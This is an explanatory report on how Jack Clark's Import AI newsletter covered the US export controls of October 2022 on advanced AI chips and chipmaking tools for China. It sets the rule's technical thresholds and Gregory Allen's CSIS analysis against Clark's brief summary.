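# Import AI on the October 2022 US chip export controls on China

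## Import AI and its writing on chips before the controls, 2020 to September 2022

*Import AI* is a newsletter about artificial intelligence research that Jack Clark, a former technology journalist, sends out about once a week. Its issue of 25 October 2022 opened with an item on new US export controls, which are legal rules that require a government licence to send a technology to a given country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, had issued the controls on 7 October to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. Clark's item consisted of three sentences and a link. He gave his reasoning about chips and AI policy in earlier issues, mainly from January 2020 and late summer 2022.

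In most issues, Clark summarises papers, products or policies, and follows each summary with a paragraph headed "Why this matters" and a link to the source. These issues end with a short piece of his own science fiction. The summaries mostly stay close to their sources. He gives his opinions in "Why this matters", often in two or three sentences, and seldom argues for them at length.

According to the biography on his website, Clark reported on computing for *The Register* and *Bloomberg BusinessWeek*, then became policy director at OpenAI, and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. The biography puts the newsletter's readership at 70,000 a week; a later profile, ITU's *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, puts it at more than 100,000. In 2022 he was also advising governments. The Commerce Department named him to its new National AI Advisory Committee that April, according to Nextgov's *27 Artificial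 Intelligence Experts First To Serve On Commerce Advisory Board* (2022), and he co-wrote Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues' *Future of compute review* (2022), a submission of evidence on computing power. He was therefore writing about chips while his company needed them and he had a voice in chip policy.

### Why training takes so many chips

Compute means the computing power used to train and run AI systems. A large language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the model predicts missing or following words in a passage, and software adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. This is repeated over hundreds of billions of word fragments. Nearly all of the work is multiplying large tables of numbers, and a graphics processing unit (GPU) can do many thousands of the individual multiplications at once. The AI chips that matter most in this report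 are two Nvidia GPUs for data centres, the A100, from 2020, and its successor, the H100.

GLM-130B, a Chinese model that Clark covered in 2022, illustrates how many chips a large model could require. *GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes training the model's 130 billion parameters on 400 billion word fragments between 6 May and 3 July 2022, using 96 servers with eight A100s each, or 768 chips in total. A single A100 working at the same pace would have needed about 120 years, and its 40 gigabytes of memory could not have held even the parameters, which fill 260 gigabytes according to Tsinghua KEG, the university group behind the model.

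The team therefore had to split the model across chips. Each group of four chips shared the arithmetic for a run of consecutive layers, and eight groups held one complete copy of the model on 32 chips. The cluster had room for 24 copies, each processing different text. Chips within a copy constantly exchange partial results, and the copies have to combine their corrections before the next step. A chip does no useful arithmetic while it waits for data from other chips, so interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data, can matter as much as the speed of the chip itself. Even after much tuning, the chips in the GLM-130B run did useful arithmetic at 32.5% of their theoretical maximum rate.

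Jack Clark told a US Senate committee in September 2022 that a frontier model required hundreds to thousands of chips running for months and cost millions to tens of millions of dollars (*Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, 2022). Those numbers now look small next to the leading AI supercomputer of March 2025, which had 200,000 chips and $7 billion of hardware, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

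Few firms can supply such chips. Nvidia designs its processors and pays the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them. The most advanced factories need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light of very short wavelength, and only the Dutch company ASML builds those. A chokepoint is a stage of production with so few suppliers that they can deny it to others. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists design, EUV lithography and fabrication as steps that a small number of actors dominate. It also explains why governments might prefer to regulate AI through hardware. Large clusters are hard to hide, computing power is easy to measure, and a seller can withhold a physical object. Access to data, algorithms or a trained model is much harder to restrict. Compute governance means using control over chips and data centres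 to influence who can build powerful AI and how.

### The chiplomacy essay

Clark's longest discussion of chips appeared in *Import AI 181* on 20 January 2020, almost three years before the controls. He was trying out a new feature, an essay about an idea instead of a research paper, and his subject was "chiplomacy", a word he had first used six issues earlier. He used it to describe what happens when countries compete for compute and other technological assets through diplomacy "of varying above and below board natures".

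He gave three examples. The first was the RISC-V Foundation's decision to move from Delaware to Switzerland. RISC-V is an open standard for the basic instructions a processor carries out, and anyone can build on it for free. Clark thought the move was meant to make it easier to work with chip designers from many countries. Calista Redmond, the foundation's chief executive, was blunter. She told Reuters, in an interview reproduced by the industry forum SemiWiki, that the foundation had met no restrictions so far but that its members were "concerned about possible geopolitical disruption". Clark's second example was American pressure on the Dutch government to stop ASML from exporting EUV machines to China. The third was a 25% import tariff on some Chinese semiconductors under the newly negotiated US–China trade deal.

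The ASML case is the closest of these to what Washington did in 2022, because it is the only one in which a government used a chokepoint to deny a rival the means of making advanced chips. A tariff makes Chinese chips more expensive for American buyers but does not limit what China can buy. RISC-V's move was a precaution by a non-profit against restrictions that no government had yet placed on it.

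Clark used oil as a precedent, drawing on *The Prize*, Daniel Yergin's history of the industry. He recalled how states had used oil companies to seize resources abroad, and how some of those companies grew strong enough to steer governments for their own ends. He expected the contest over technology to be worse. The comparison works well for the concentration of supply and for the way private companies become instruments of foreign policy. It works less well for the effects of an embargo, because a country that cannot buy chips, unlike one without oil deposits, can try to learn to make its own, and the embargo gives it a strong reason to do so.

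Clark's one forecast depends on that possibility. He wrote that China and the West already had separate software, cloud services and networks, but still shared chips and the machinery for making them. American trade policy had encouraged China to invest in its own chip architectures, but he thought it had not yet led China to invest heavily in inventing fabrication technologies. If China did so, then "in about twenty years", or around 2040, the two sides would probably use different techniques and materials for advanced chips. He imagined, for instance, two schools of manufacturing developing as chipmakers began to stack transistors in layers.

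Clark's prediction was conditional and described a slow divergence. He did not guess whether the Chinese branch would be better or worse, or how China would manage in the meantime. He also hardly mentioned AI in the essay. He treated compute as a resource worth fighting over, but did not discuss what a country could no longer train if it lost the fight.

### Chinese models in the summer of 2022

By mid-2022 Clark was following Chinese model training closely in the newsletter. That summer, he reported in *Import AI 299* that Tsinghua researchers had released GLM-130B, and called it the world's best public, open-source language model. He thought this was "a pretty big deal", partly because of the capabilities it gave researchers and partly because the best open model now came from China.

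The test results support his description of GLM-130B as the best open model. Zeng and colleagues place it ahead of its main open rivals, OPT-175B from Facebook and BLOOM-176B, on the standard English tests they compare. On LAMBADA, where a model must guess the last word of a passage, it scored 80.2% against 76.2% for OpenAI's GPT-3. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, it led GPT-3 by less than one percentage point, and GPT-3 was by then two years old. The strongest models were closed, so having the best open model did not mean that a Chinese laboratory had reached the front of the field.

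Clark also understated how much hardware the project used, which is what an export control restricts. He wrote that the team had used around 400 A100s, donated by a local start-up, and The Decoder, a technology news site, printed the same figure. The true count was 768.

He drew no conclusion from the fact that the chips were American, though the team's history suggests that he could have. According to Tsinghua KEG, the project was short of computing power from the start. In March 2022, still without enough, the researchers made test runs on Nvidia hardware and three Chinese platforms: Huawei's Ascend 910, Hygon and Sunway. After much rewriting, they got their training code to work on all of them, "frankly, a surprising achievement". They did the full run on A100s because the start-up Zhipu.AI offered them a cluster in late April. The episode shows that Chinese alternatives existed and could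 run the code, but that China's best open model was trained on Nvidia machines. It isn't a fair comparison of the chips, since the team took what a sponsor would lend.

The other item was about PanGu-Coder, a Huawei system that writes code from descriptions in ordinary language. Clark called it "another illustration of the 'fast follower' nature of Chinese labs" because it appeared about a year after OpenAI publicly launched Codex, the model behind the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. He found the pace surprising and noted that few universities had managed anything similar, because they lacked the computing resources and skill.

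*PanGu-Coder* (Christopoulou, Lampouras and colleagues, 2022) reports results equal to or better than those of similarly sized models, including Codex. That comparison covers only small models, since the larger of Huawei's two versions had 2.6 billion parameters. Huawei designs its own AI chips, and its engineers had built an earlier language model, PanGu-α, to train across 2,048 Ascend 910s. But for PanGu-Coder they used Nvidia V100s, the generation before the A100.

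Other evidence supports Clark's reading. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, observed that Chinese developers had released models larger than GPT-3 within a year of its announcement, and took size as a rough proxy for performance. Size is a very rough proxy, though, since GLM-130B beat ERNIE Titan 3.0, a Chinese model with twice as many parameters, by wide margins on tests in Chinese. There is good evidence that Chinese developers imitated GPT-3 quickly, but it is harder to establish from parameter counts how good their models were.

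Clark did state one preference on chip policy that summer. In the previous issue, he discussed an argument by the researcher Bharath Ramsundar that money for AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend) would do more good in American chip factories. Clark replied that the two did not compete for the same funds, and that semiconductors "desperately" needed more funding because production was in "some unstable geographies". He was arguing for making more chips in safer places, and his reply did not address whether to deny chips to anyone.

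### The order to Nvidia and the three bets

On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export A100s or H100s to China, including Hong Kong, or to Russia. Nvidia disclosed the notice in a regulatory filing five days later. AMD had also received a notice, which it believed applied to its MI250 data-centre AI chip. According to SiliconANGLE's *US restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China and Russia* (2022), the requirement also covered future Nvidia chips, but only those that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of data exchange between chips.

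Nvidia estimated that $400 million in sales was at risk, about 7% of the revenue it expected that quarter. The government soon softened the terms, allowing Nvidia to make the exports it needed to finish developing the H100, to support American customers of the A100 until March 2023, and to fill orders through its Hong Kong facility until September 2023. CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, summarised the official reason for the restrictions as the risk that the chips would go to a "military end use" or "military end user". CSET's researchers had shown in June that the Chinese military was seeking advanced American-designed chips through intermediary distributors.

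Clark covered the order in *Import AI 301* on 6 September, under the line "CHIP-LOMACY becomes a CHIP-XODUS". He described it as a ban, although it was a licence requirement, and as a significant escalation of the moves he had written about in 2020. He then listed the "implicit bets" he saw behind it.

The first belief, which Clark attributed to "some people in the US government", was that AI training chips are important and that the United States should not sell them freely to a rival. His reporting from that summer lends it support, since a donated cluster of A100s had been enough to turn a stalled university project into the best open model in the world. But PanGu-Coder's developers trained it on V100s, older chips that the order did not cover, so the order would not have prevented a model of that size.

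The next bet was that American chips are "meaningfully differentiated" from Chinese ones, or more advanced. Without such a gap, the policy would shift Nvidia's sales to Huawei. The choices of the GLM-130B and PanGu-Coder teams are consistent with a gap in 2022, and the trial runs on Ascend and other Chinese chips suggest that it could be bridged. In the chiplomacy essay, Clark had asked how long a gap lasts once the weaker side has every reason to close it. He referred back to that essay here but did not return to the question.

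Clark was most tentative about the last bet, which he introduced with "there may be". The bet was that "powerful capabilities are going to be unlocked in the future", so it makes little sense to sell the infrastructure for them to a country with which tensions are rising. The official explanation did not go that far. An official worried about military users could justify the order by what A100s already did in 2022, but Clark was suggesting that someone in Washington might be acting on a forecast about AI.

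That suggestion is the newsletter's clearest link between compute and AI policy before the October rule. In 2020 it had treated chips as a strategic resource like oil, but here they matter because of what future models trained on them might do, so a decision about exports is also a decision about who gets to build those models. The premise was contested at the time. The same issue covered a survey of 480 researchers in natural language processing, most of whom doubted that scaling up current systems could solve practically any important problem in their field, and 72% of whom thought the field focused too much on scale. Clark had more confidence in scaling. Discussing an essay on the limits of language models co-written by Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, he allowed "some % chance" that with enough data such models would gain abilities LeCun thought impossible.

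So he probably had some sympathy with the third bet, but he did not endorse any of the three. He described them as bets that "people" were making, did not estimate their chances of success, and made no recommendation.

His Senate testimony on 29 September, eight days before BIS issued its rule, does not settle the matter either. Clark said that China and the United States were "at roughly the same point in AI development", and cited GLM-130B and Huawei's PanGu among his evidence. That claim is hard to reconcile with "fast follower", because PanGu was a replication of GPT-3 that arrived eleven months after the original. He recommended full funding for the CHIPS and Science Act (the new law subsidising American chipmaking and research), a public computing facility for academic researchers, and better measurement of AI progress at home and abroad. The written testimony contains no recommendation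 on export controls.

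## What the rule of 7 October 2022 restricted

The October rule applied to every seller, not only the companies that had received the August letters, and it added controls on the machines, parts and skills used to make chips. The legal text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), gave military and human rights reasons for the rule. It said China's armed forces were using advanced computing to speed up decisions, run autonomous systems and improve calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also said the Chinese government was using AI to track citizens "without regard for basic human rights".

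The officials mentioned China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, but they treated AI as a means to these ends. They didn't forecast what future models might do, the last of the bets that Clark had suspected were behind the letters. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, had come closer to such a forecast in a speech in September. *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (2023), in *The American Journal of International Law*, quotes the speech, in which he said that Washington had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". That is a reason to withhold chips even from a buyer with no military customers, though Sullivan was talking about a lead in chips, not about what AI would become.

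### A licence requirement that works as a ban

BIS required a licence to send certain chips and machines to China, rather than formally banning their sale. It said it would review most applications with a presumption of denial, which means refusing unless there is a special reason to agree. The seller has to show why a particular sale is safe, and an official can refuse without proving anything about the buyer. Clark linked to Gregory Allen's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, which described the chip controls as "de jure a new license requirement but de facto a ban".

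BIS nevertheless expected the chip controls to add about 1,600 licence applications a year. Using licence requirements also makes the policy easier to loosen, because officials can change the standard of review without changing the technical limits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes a change to case-by-case review for some chips just below the frontier.

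The controls on chipmaking machines took effect on 7 October, those on American staff on 12 October, and those on AI chips and supercomputers on 21 October. All were in force when Clark's item appeared on 25 October.

### The chip threshold

A chip needed a licence if it was both fast at arithmetic and fast at exchanging data with other chips. BIS measured arithmetic speed by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits, and set the limit at 4,800. Chips can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so the multiplication puts arithmetic on numbers of different lengths on one scale. A chip reaches 4,800 with 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

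Allen gives the limit as 300 trillion operations per second, which is right only for 16-bit arithmetic. A chip that performed 300 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and scored no higher at other bit lengths, would score 2,400, well below the limit of 4,800.

BIS used the highest theoretical speed the chip's maker claimed, at whichever bit length gave the largest product of speed and bit length. It did not count the higher speeds that makers advertise for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros.

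The limit on interconnect speed was 600 gigabytes per second, summed over all of a chip's connections in both directions. Traffic between the chip and its working memory did not count. According to Allen, the White House was trying to restrict chips designed to be networked together in data centres without restricting the powerful processors in games consoles, which work on their own.

Nvidia's A100 exceeded both limits. Nvidia's (2021) data sheet lists 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 624 trillion at 8 bits, and either figure produces a score of 4,992. (At 64 bits the score is only 1,248, but the highest one counts.) The A100 exchanges data with other GPUs at 600 gigabytes per second over a link called NVLink, and its ordinary connection to the rest of the server adds 64. Its score was 4% over the arithmetic limit, and NVLink alone exactly matched the data-transfer limit,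 so BIS had evidently set both limits with this chip in mind.

Within weeks of the rule, Nvidia was selling a version of the A100 for China, the A800. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs* (2023) lists only one difference from the A100, an NVLink speed of 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600.

| | Limit | A100 | A800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits × trillions of operations per second | 4,800 | 4,992 | 4,992 |
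| Transfer rate to other chips, GB/s | 600 | 664 | 464 |
| Over both limits? | | Yes | No |

A chip needed a licence under the threshold only if it exceeded both limits, so the A800 could be as fast at arithmetic as the A100 it replaced. Slowing down an A100 with software would not have been enough, because the rule covered any chip that buyers could program to reach the limit. Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022) quotes an Nvidia spokesperson as saying that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". Nvidia also said that the A800 had gone into production in the third quarter, so the company had probably started work on it in response to the August letter, which set similar criteria.

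Wayne Lam, an analyst at CCS Insight, told Reuters that the A800 was a clear downgrade for a data centre with thousands of chips. Its NVLink connection was a third slower, but training slows by less than that because link speed matters only while chips are waiting for data. If chips spend a fifth of each training step exchanging data over NVLink, that part takes one and a half times as long at two-thirds of the speed, and the whole step takes 10% longer. NVLink connects chips inside one server, and the change did not affect the network between servers. A later CSIS paper, *Where the Chips Fall*, faults BIS for putting too much weight on interconnect speed. BIS revised the limits in October 2023, and Lenovo withdrew its A800 products that month.

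The rule also required a licence for chips below the threshold if the seller knew they would go into a supercomputer in China. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system capable of 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations per second) in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaflops in 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 6,400 square feet of floor). An A100 or A800 can reach 19.5 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so about 5,130 of them would qualify. The 768 chips used to train GLM-130B total 15 petaflops. A Chinese laboratory could therefore have built a cluster of A800s several times that size without meeting the definition, and an even larger one by spreading the machines over more floor space.

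### Factories and toolmakers in China

BIS also required a licence for any item under US export jurisdiction that a seller knew was going to a factory in China that made certain kinds of advanced chips. If it had restricted only finished chips, Chinese firms could have used American machines to make their own.

Logic chips, which include GPUs and other processors, do calculations. They are made of transistors, tiny switches in which a voltage on a "gate" turns the current through a channel on or off. In the older, planar design, the gate lies on top of a flat channel, and more current leaks past it as transistors shrink. In a FinFET, the channel stands up like a fin and the gate covers it on three sides. In the newer gate-all-around design, the gate surrounds the channel on all sides. The rule covered factories making logic chips with non-planar transistors, or at the generation known as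 16/14 nanometres or a later one. (These figures name manufacturing generations and no longer measure a part of the transistor.) The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, blurred the two criteria, but either is enough under the legal text. The A100 is a 7-nanometre chip, according to a presentation by the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (2021), so any Chinese factory capable of copying it would fall well within the rule.

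The other limits concerned memory. DRAM is a computer's working memory, which loses its data when the power goes off. The rule covered DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less. Half-pitch is half the distance between neighbouring lines in the repeating pattern of memory cells. NAND is the flash memory in phones and storage drives, which keeps data without power. Manufacturers stack its cells in layers to fit more memory on a chip, and the rule covered NAND with 128 layers or more.

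These limits applied to the factory, so an American supplier needed a licence to sell even an old machine or a simple spare part to a plant that crossed one of them. A seller that could not find out what a factory made still needed a licence to supply it with chipmaking equipment, materials, software or technology. BIS also required a licence to sell any factory in China eleven types of machine that deposit very thin layers of metals such as cobalt and tungsten.

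Chinese-owned factories faced the presumption of denial, but if the owner had its headquarters in the United States or in one of two groups of mostly friendly countries, BIS would decide case by case, considering the level of technology, the customers and the owner's plans for complying. TSMC and the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix, which all had plants in China, received one-year licences. This exception did not extend to AI chips, so an American company with a data centre in China could not get A100s for it on easier terms than a Chinese company could.

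China might also respond by building its own chipmaking machines, and BIS restricted the parts for those too. Allen describes this as a control on components that appear on the Commerce Control List, the US register of sensitive goods. The legal text is broader and covers any item under US jurisdiction that a seller knows will be used to develop or produce such machines in China. It applies to older machines as well as advanced ones, including lithography equipment for patterns just under 2.5 micrometres, more than a hundred times coarser than 16 nanometres. American suppliers would therefore have needed a licence even to supply a Chinese company building tools for very old kinds of chip.

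### Goods made abroad and American staff

A Chinese company could also order chips of its own design from TSMC's factories in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to such chips if they are made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. The factory needs a US licence to ship a chip above the threshold to China if the designers used American software or the factory depends on American machines, even though no American company is a party to the sale. The designer may need a licence even earlier, because BIS also required one to send production files for such a chip out of China when a Chinese company had created them with software under US jurisdiction.

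The rule covered nearly all advanced chips as long as nobody could make them without American tools, and Allen wrote that no advanced factory in the world could. According to the journal's summary, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers might build machines without American technology and sell them to China, so the policy depended on their governments' cooperation.

BIS applied a stricter version of the restriction on foreign manufacturing to 28 Chinese organisations on its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign bodies that it considers a risk to US security or foreign policy. This version covered chips of any performance. The 28 included supercomputing centres, universities, the surveillance company Dahua and the AI company SenseTime. They also included Hygon and Sunway, whose hardware the GLM-130B team had tried. Huawei had been under a similar rule since 2020.

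A separate provision required "US persons", meaning American companies and individuals, to get a licence to ship, help to ship or service items for advanced chip production in China, even if the items were outside US jurisdiction. An American engineer therefore needed a licence to repair a wholly Japanese machine in an advanced Chinese factory. The legal basis was an existing power to control American support for weapons of mass destruction. Until then, the restrictions had generally applied only to people who knew that their work contributed to a prohibited use. BIS argued that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry made it too hard to tell whether work did so, and therefore required a licence even where the final use was unknown. Many American executives, engineers and scientists in China's chip industry soon resigned, lost their jobs or moved to other posts, according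 to the journal's summary.

### What stayed legal

Chips below either limit stayed on sale to most Chinese buyers. These included the A800 and older data-centre chips such as the V100, which Huawei had used to train PanGu-Coder. The V100's NVLink runs at 300 gigabytes per second, half the A100's rate, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility. Sellers still had to follow the Entity List and the older rules on military users.

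Chinese owners could keep their existing A100s, and suppliers could continue to repair them and update their software, provided the chips were not in a supercomputer. American toolmakers could sell most older equipment to factories they knew made only less advanced chips. Until April 2023, a temporary licence let companies from outside China and other restricted countries use Chinese plants to assemble and test controlled chips for customers elsewhere.

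The rule left a larger gap for high-bandwidth memory, the fast DRAM that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. It limited Chinese memory makers' access to equipment, but Chinese companies could still import the memory itself in large volumes. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* dates the first country-wide restriction on it to December 2024. The 2022 rule also left open how far Chinese companies could use restricted chips through cloud services without importing them. A year later, in comments on the revised controls, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, still counted cloud access among the unresolved issues (CNAS, 2023).

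## What the newsletter said on 25 October 2022, and the analysis it recommended

Clark published two issues between the release of the rule and his first mention of it. In *Import AI 305*, dated 11 October, he summarised the White House's new "Bill of Rights" for AI, a list of protections such as being told when an automated system is in use. He wrote that its importance would depend on whether the White House could hold federal agencies to it and whether outside developers complied. *Import AI 306*, dated 17 October, covered only research, including a program that played the board game Diplomacy as well as human experts.

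*Import AI 307*, on 25 October, began with the rule, under the heading "The single best thing to read about the China chip controls" and the line "What CHIPLOMACY looks like", which used Clark's word from 2020. Clark recommended and linked to a "great writeup" by Greg Allen. He summarised it as saying that the controls were "a powerful and overlapping set of policy actions" which together were "designed to destroy China's burgeoning chip industry". He called "these sanctions" a "huge deal" and said the Chinese government would probably respond, adding "be prepared".

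The item gives no chip thresholds, no estimate of the effect on Chinese model training and no argument about compute governance. It doesn't mention that the controls covered AI chips, and the term "AI" appears only in the title of Allen's paper. It also lacks the "Why this matters" paragraph that Clark gave every other news item in the issue. *AI Chips Spark International Tension*, a short news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, did report that the rules covered chips with processing and interconnection speeds on a par with the A100's.

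In the same issue, Clark wrote at more length about who should have access to powerful AI. Stability AI had raised $101 million after releasing the weights (the trained parameters) of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and Clark thought the debate over how such models should spread would have "a major influence" on the field. He also expected the group CarperAI to put the most capable language model yet onto the open internet, and warned that this would make misuse more dangerous. Clark did not connect these items to the chip controls, but they are relevant because a Chinese laboratory that could not buy A100s could still download such a model, and running or adapting a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one.

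Clark wrote about China in *Import AI 309* in November and *Import AI 312* in December, but did not discuss the controls again in either issue. The December item was about a Chinese competition in AI security. Clark listed the organisations behind a report on the competition, including the surveillance company Dahua, but did not mention that Dahua was one of the 28 organisations subject to the strictest version of the rule.

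### Why Allen thought a chip ban would fail on its own

Allen had been director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center before he joined CSIS. His paper begins with an objection critics had raised to the August letters to Nvidia and AMD. They argued that Chinese chip designers could not win customers because their chips were slower than Nvidia's, and could not catch up because they had too few customers to fund better chips. A ban on American chips would give them those customers. It would hurt Chinese data-centre companies at first but help China's chip designers in the long run.

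Allen calls this reasoning "sound" and supports it with a Fubon Securities estimate that Nvidia had 95% of AI chip sales in China. A ban would therefore open almost the entire market to Chinese suppliers. Nvidia kept its customers partly through CUDA, the software that programmers use to run calculations on its chips. A company that leaves CUDA has to solve many hard programming problems that Nvidia and its customers have already solved. Few companies would do that by choice, but a ban would give all of China's AI companies a reason to do it together, and the resulting software could compete with CUDA in other countries.

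He replies that the October rule also blocked the ways around a chip ban. He describes four "chokeholds", the first being the ban itself. He argues that it had to cover civilian buyers because narrower bans had failed. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to China's National University of Defense Technology, which builds supercomputers for the military. The university bought them through shell companies, and its newer supercomputers still ran on the latest Xeons.

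Chinese companies could respond by designing their own AI chips and paying TSMC to make them. Allen's second chokehold is on chip design software, which comes mainly from three companies with most of their staff in the United States. The name is a little misleading, because in Allen's own account the new obstacle comes at the factory. A designer might use a pirated copy of the software, but no manufacturer abroad could make the resulting AI chip for China without risking its access to American machines. The 28 listed organisations already faced refusal if they tried to buy the software. *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (Rasser and Wolf, 2022), published by the national security site Lawfare, divides the rule into five parts and does not list a general ban on design software among them.

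That left what Allen called an "all-Chinese" supply chain, in which a company designs a chip with pirated software and has it made in China on older equipment. He saw this as an extension of a plan Huawei had already announced. The third chokehold, on chipmaking machines, was meant to stop it. SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips, had begun mass production at 14 nanometres only that year, eight years after Intel. Allen thought Washington was trying to shut down that production line and the most advanced plants of the memory maker YMTC. Advanced factories need constant visits from their suppliers' engineers, so a plant could fail without them even if it had all its machines. But Chinese companies had been buying equipment far faster than they needed it, and Allen could not say how long their stocks would last.

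China's final way around the controls was to build the chipmaking machines itself, and the fourth chokehold cut off the American components it would need. Allen wrote that without those parts, Chinese toolmakers would be "starting from scratch" against seventy years of accumulated American work.

The argument answers the critics convincingly because it shows why the October rule was more than a larger version of the August letters. But it depends on Japanese and Dutch cooperation, which neither government had agreed to when Clark wrote. Rasser and Wolf estimated that Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASM International in the Netherlands could produce substitutes for the restricted American machines within months, and that Chinese factories might therefore have equivalent tools as early as 2023. Japanese and Dutch engineers working for non-American companies could also keep servicing machines in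 China.

### Allen's view of Washington's motives

Allen drew three conclusions about the Biden administration. First, it expected China to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, hack companies and set up shell companies to escape the controls, and it had decided that half measures would not work. Second, it wanted to preserve American power over chips for the long term, so it aimed at a few Chinese targets instead of trying to push the whole economy into recession, as that year's measures against Russia were intended to do. Third, it believed that "the hype about the transformative potential of AI" was real.

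The last conclusion resembles the third of Clark's September bets, though Clark had put it tentatively and Allen stated it as something the policy signalled. But the policy fits equally well with the military and human rights reasons that BIS gave.

Allen's best evidence is how the threshold would work over time. He says the administration meant to keep it fixed while chips elsewhere improved, so that a limit affecting few products in 2022 would affect more each year. *US restricts GPU sales to China*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, quotes a briefing in which officials had told reporters much the same. If the best chips doubled in speed every two years, a buyer held at a fixed limit would have chips a quarter as fast as the best after four years, and about 3% as fast after ten.

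Under the rule, Nvidia could still sell China processors with ever faster arithmetic as long as it kept their interconnect speed under the limit. The gap Allen predicted would therefore appear first in interconnect speed, a narrower disadvantage than being "stuck behind", as he put it.

### The gaps Allen listed

Allen supported the policy, calling it "an astutely targeted step forward", but he ended with a list of problems. The controls covered American-owned companies in China but not Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. He imagined several Chinese cloud companies ordering 10% more AI chips than they needed for dozens of data centres abroad, then smuggling the surplus home. The original purchase would be legal, so nobody would have to lie about it.

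Another problem was the slow pace of blacklisting. Cambricon, a leading Chinese designer of AI chips, was not on the Entity List, even though its customers included blacklisted companies that supplied supercomputers to the Chinese military. BIS had partly addressed this on 7 October by changing its rules so that it could block exports to any Chinese organisation within 60 days, but a buyer could set up a new shell company in days or weeks.

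Allen also worried about the chips that the rule did not cover. China's share of the world's chipmaking capacity had grown from 9% in 2011 to 16% in 2021, nearly all of it in older generations. Washing machines, cars and aircraft still use these chips, and the shortages of the previous two years had shown how damaging a lack of them could be. If China invested in that part of the market, it could gain a chokepoint of its own. He also suspected that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was paying for open-source design tools that Chinese companies could use freely.

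The remaining problems were a lack of allied participation and too few staff at BIS. The US had consulted its allies but acted alone, whereas every major chip-producing country except China had joined the controls on Russia. BIS had a much harder job than before, yet most of its budget increase was for unrelated work such as regulating exports of small firearms. Allen thought this shortfall was perhaps the most important gap. Evading the controls had become worth billions of dollars to Chinese and Russian organisations, and he saw little sign that Congress would increase enforcement spending to match.

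Clark mentions none of these problems in his item. He describes the controls as powerful but doesn't say that their leading advocate doubted whether the government could enforce them.

### How Clark's summary differs from the paper

"Overlapping" is a fair description of Allen's four chokeholds. "Designed to destroy China's burgeoning chip industry" is less accurate, though it is easy to read Allen that way, since he wrote of "strangling large segments of the Chinese technology industry" and of "an intent to kill". But he said Washington wanted to kill specific targets: the roughly 28 listed chip design and supercomputing organisations, SMIC's 14-nanometre line and YMTC's best plants. He also wrote of "a limited set of Chinese targets". Most of China's chip factories made older products, and Allen feared that they would become too important, rather than expecting them to disappear. A second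 CSIS paper restated his four points and said their purpose was to "limit" China's development in microelectronics.

Clark also mentioned only the damage to the chip industry and left out the AI industry, the target Allen names first. For a newsletter about AI, this omission matters more than the exaggeration. In Allen's account, Washington restricts chip factories and toolmakers so that China cannot replace the AI chips it can no longer buy.

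The word "sanctions" is a smaller error, but it changes the meaning. Governments usually impose sanctions to punish a country or change its behaviour, and can offer to lift them if it does change. Allen describes controls intended to preserve a lead, and he names nothing China could do to get them lifted. A government facing such controls has less reason to negotiate and more reason to build its own supply chain.

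Clark himself added the prediction that China would respond. Allen expected evasion, subsidies and a push into older chips, but did not discuss retaliation. Clark did not say what form a response might take or who should prepare for it, so the prediction was hard to get wrong. It did come true. CSIS's *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls* connects the 2022 rule with China's later ban on using products from the American memory maker Micron in critical infrastructure, and its licensing of exports of gallium and germanium, two materials used in chips.

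Clark also gave his readers only one side of a dispute by recommending a single paper. *Xi Jinping's tough choices in the chip wars* (Collier, 2022) had already contrasted Allen's paper with an "opposing" analysis by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, who, like Allen, is a former Pentagon official.

### Questions that other writers asked

Writers on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers worry that advanced AI could threaten human survival, began discussing the consequences for AI almost immediately. *US restricts GPU sales to China* came out before the Commerce Department had published its own account of the rule. It welcomed slower Chinese progress in military AI but warned that the controls could weaken American leverage. As long as Chinese developers depend on American chips, Washington can threaten to withhold them, for instance to make those developers take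 safety precautions. If it cuts off the supply in 2022, China will learn to do without American chips, and the threat may be worthless by the time AI becomes dangerous.

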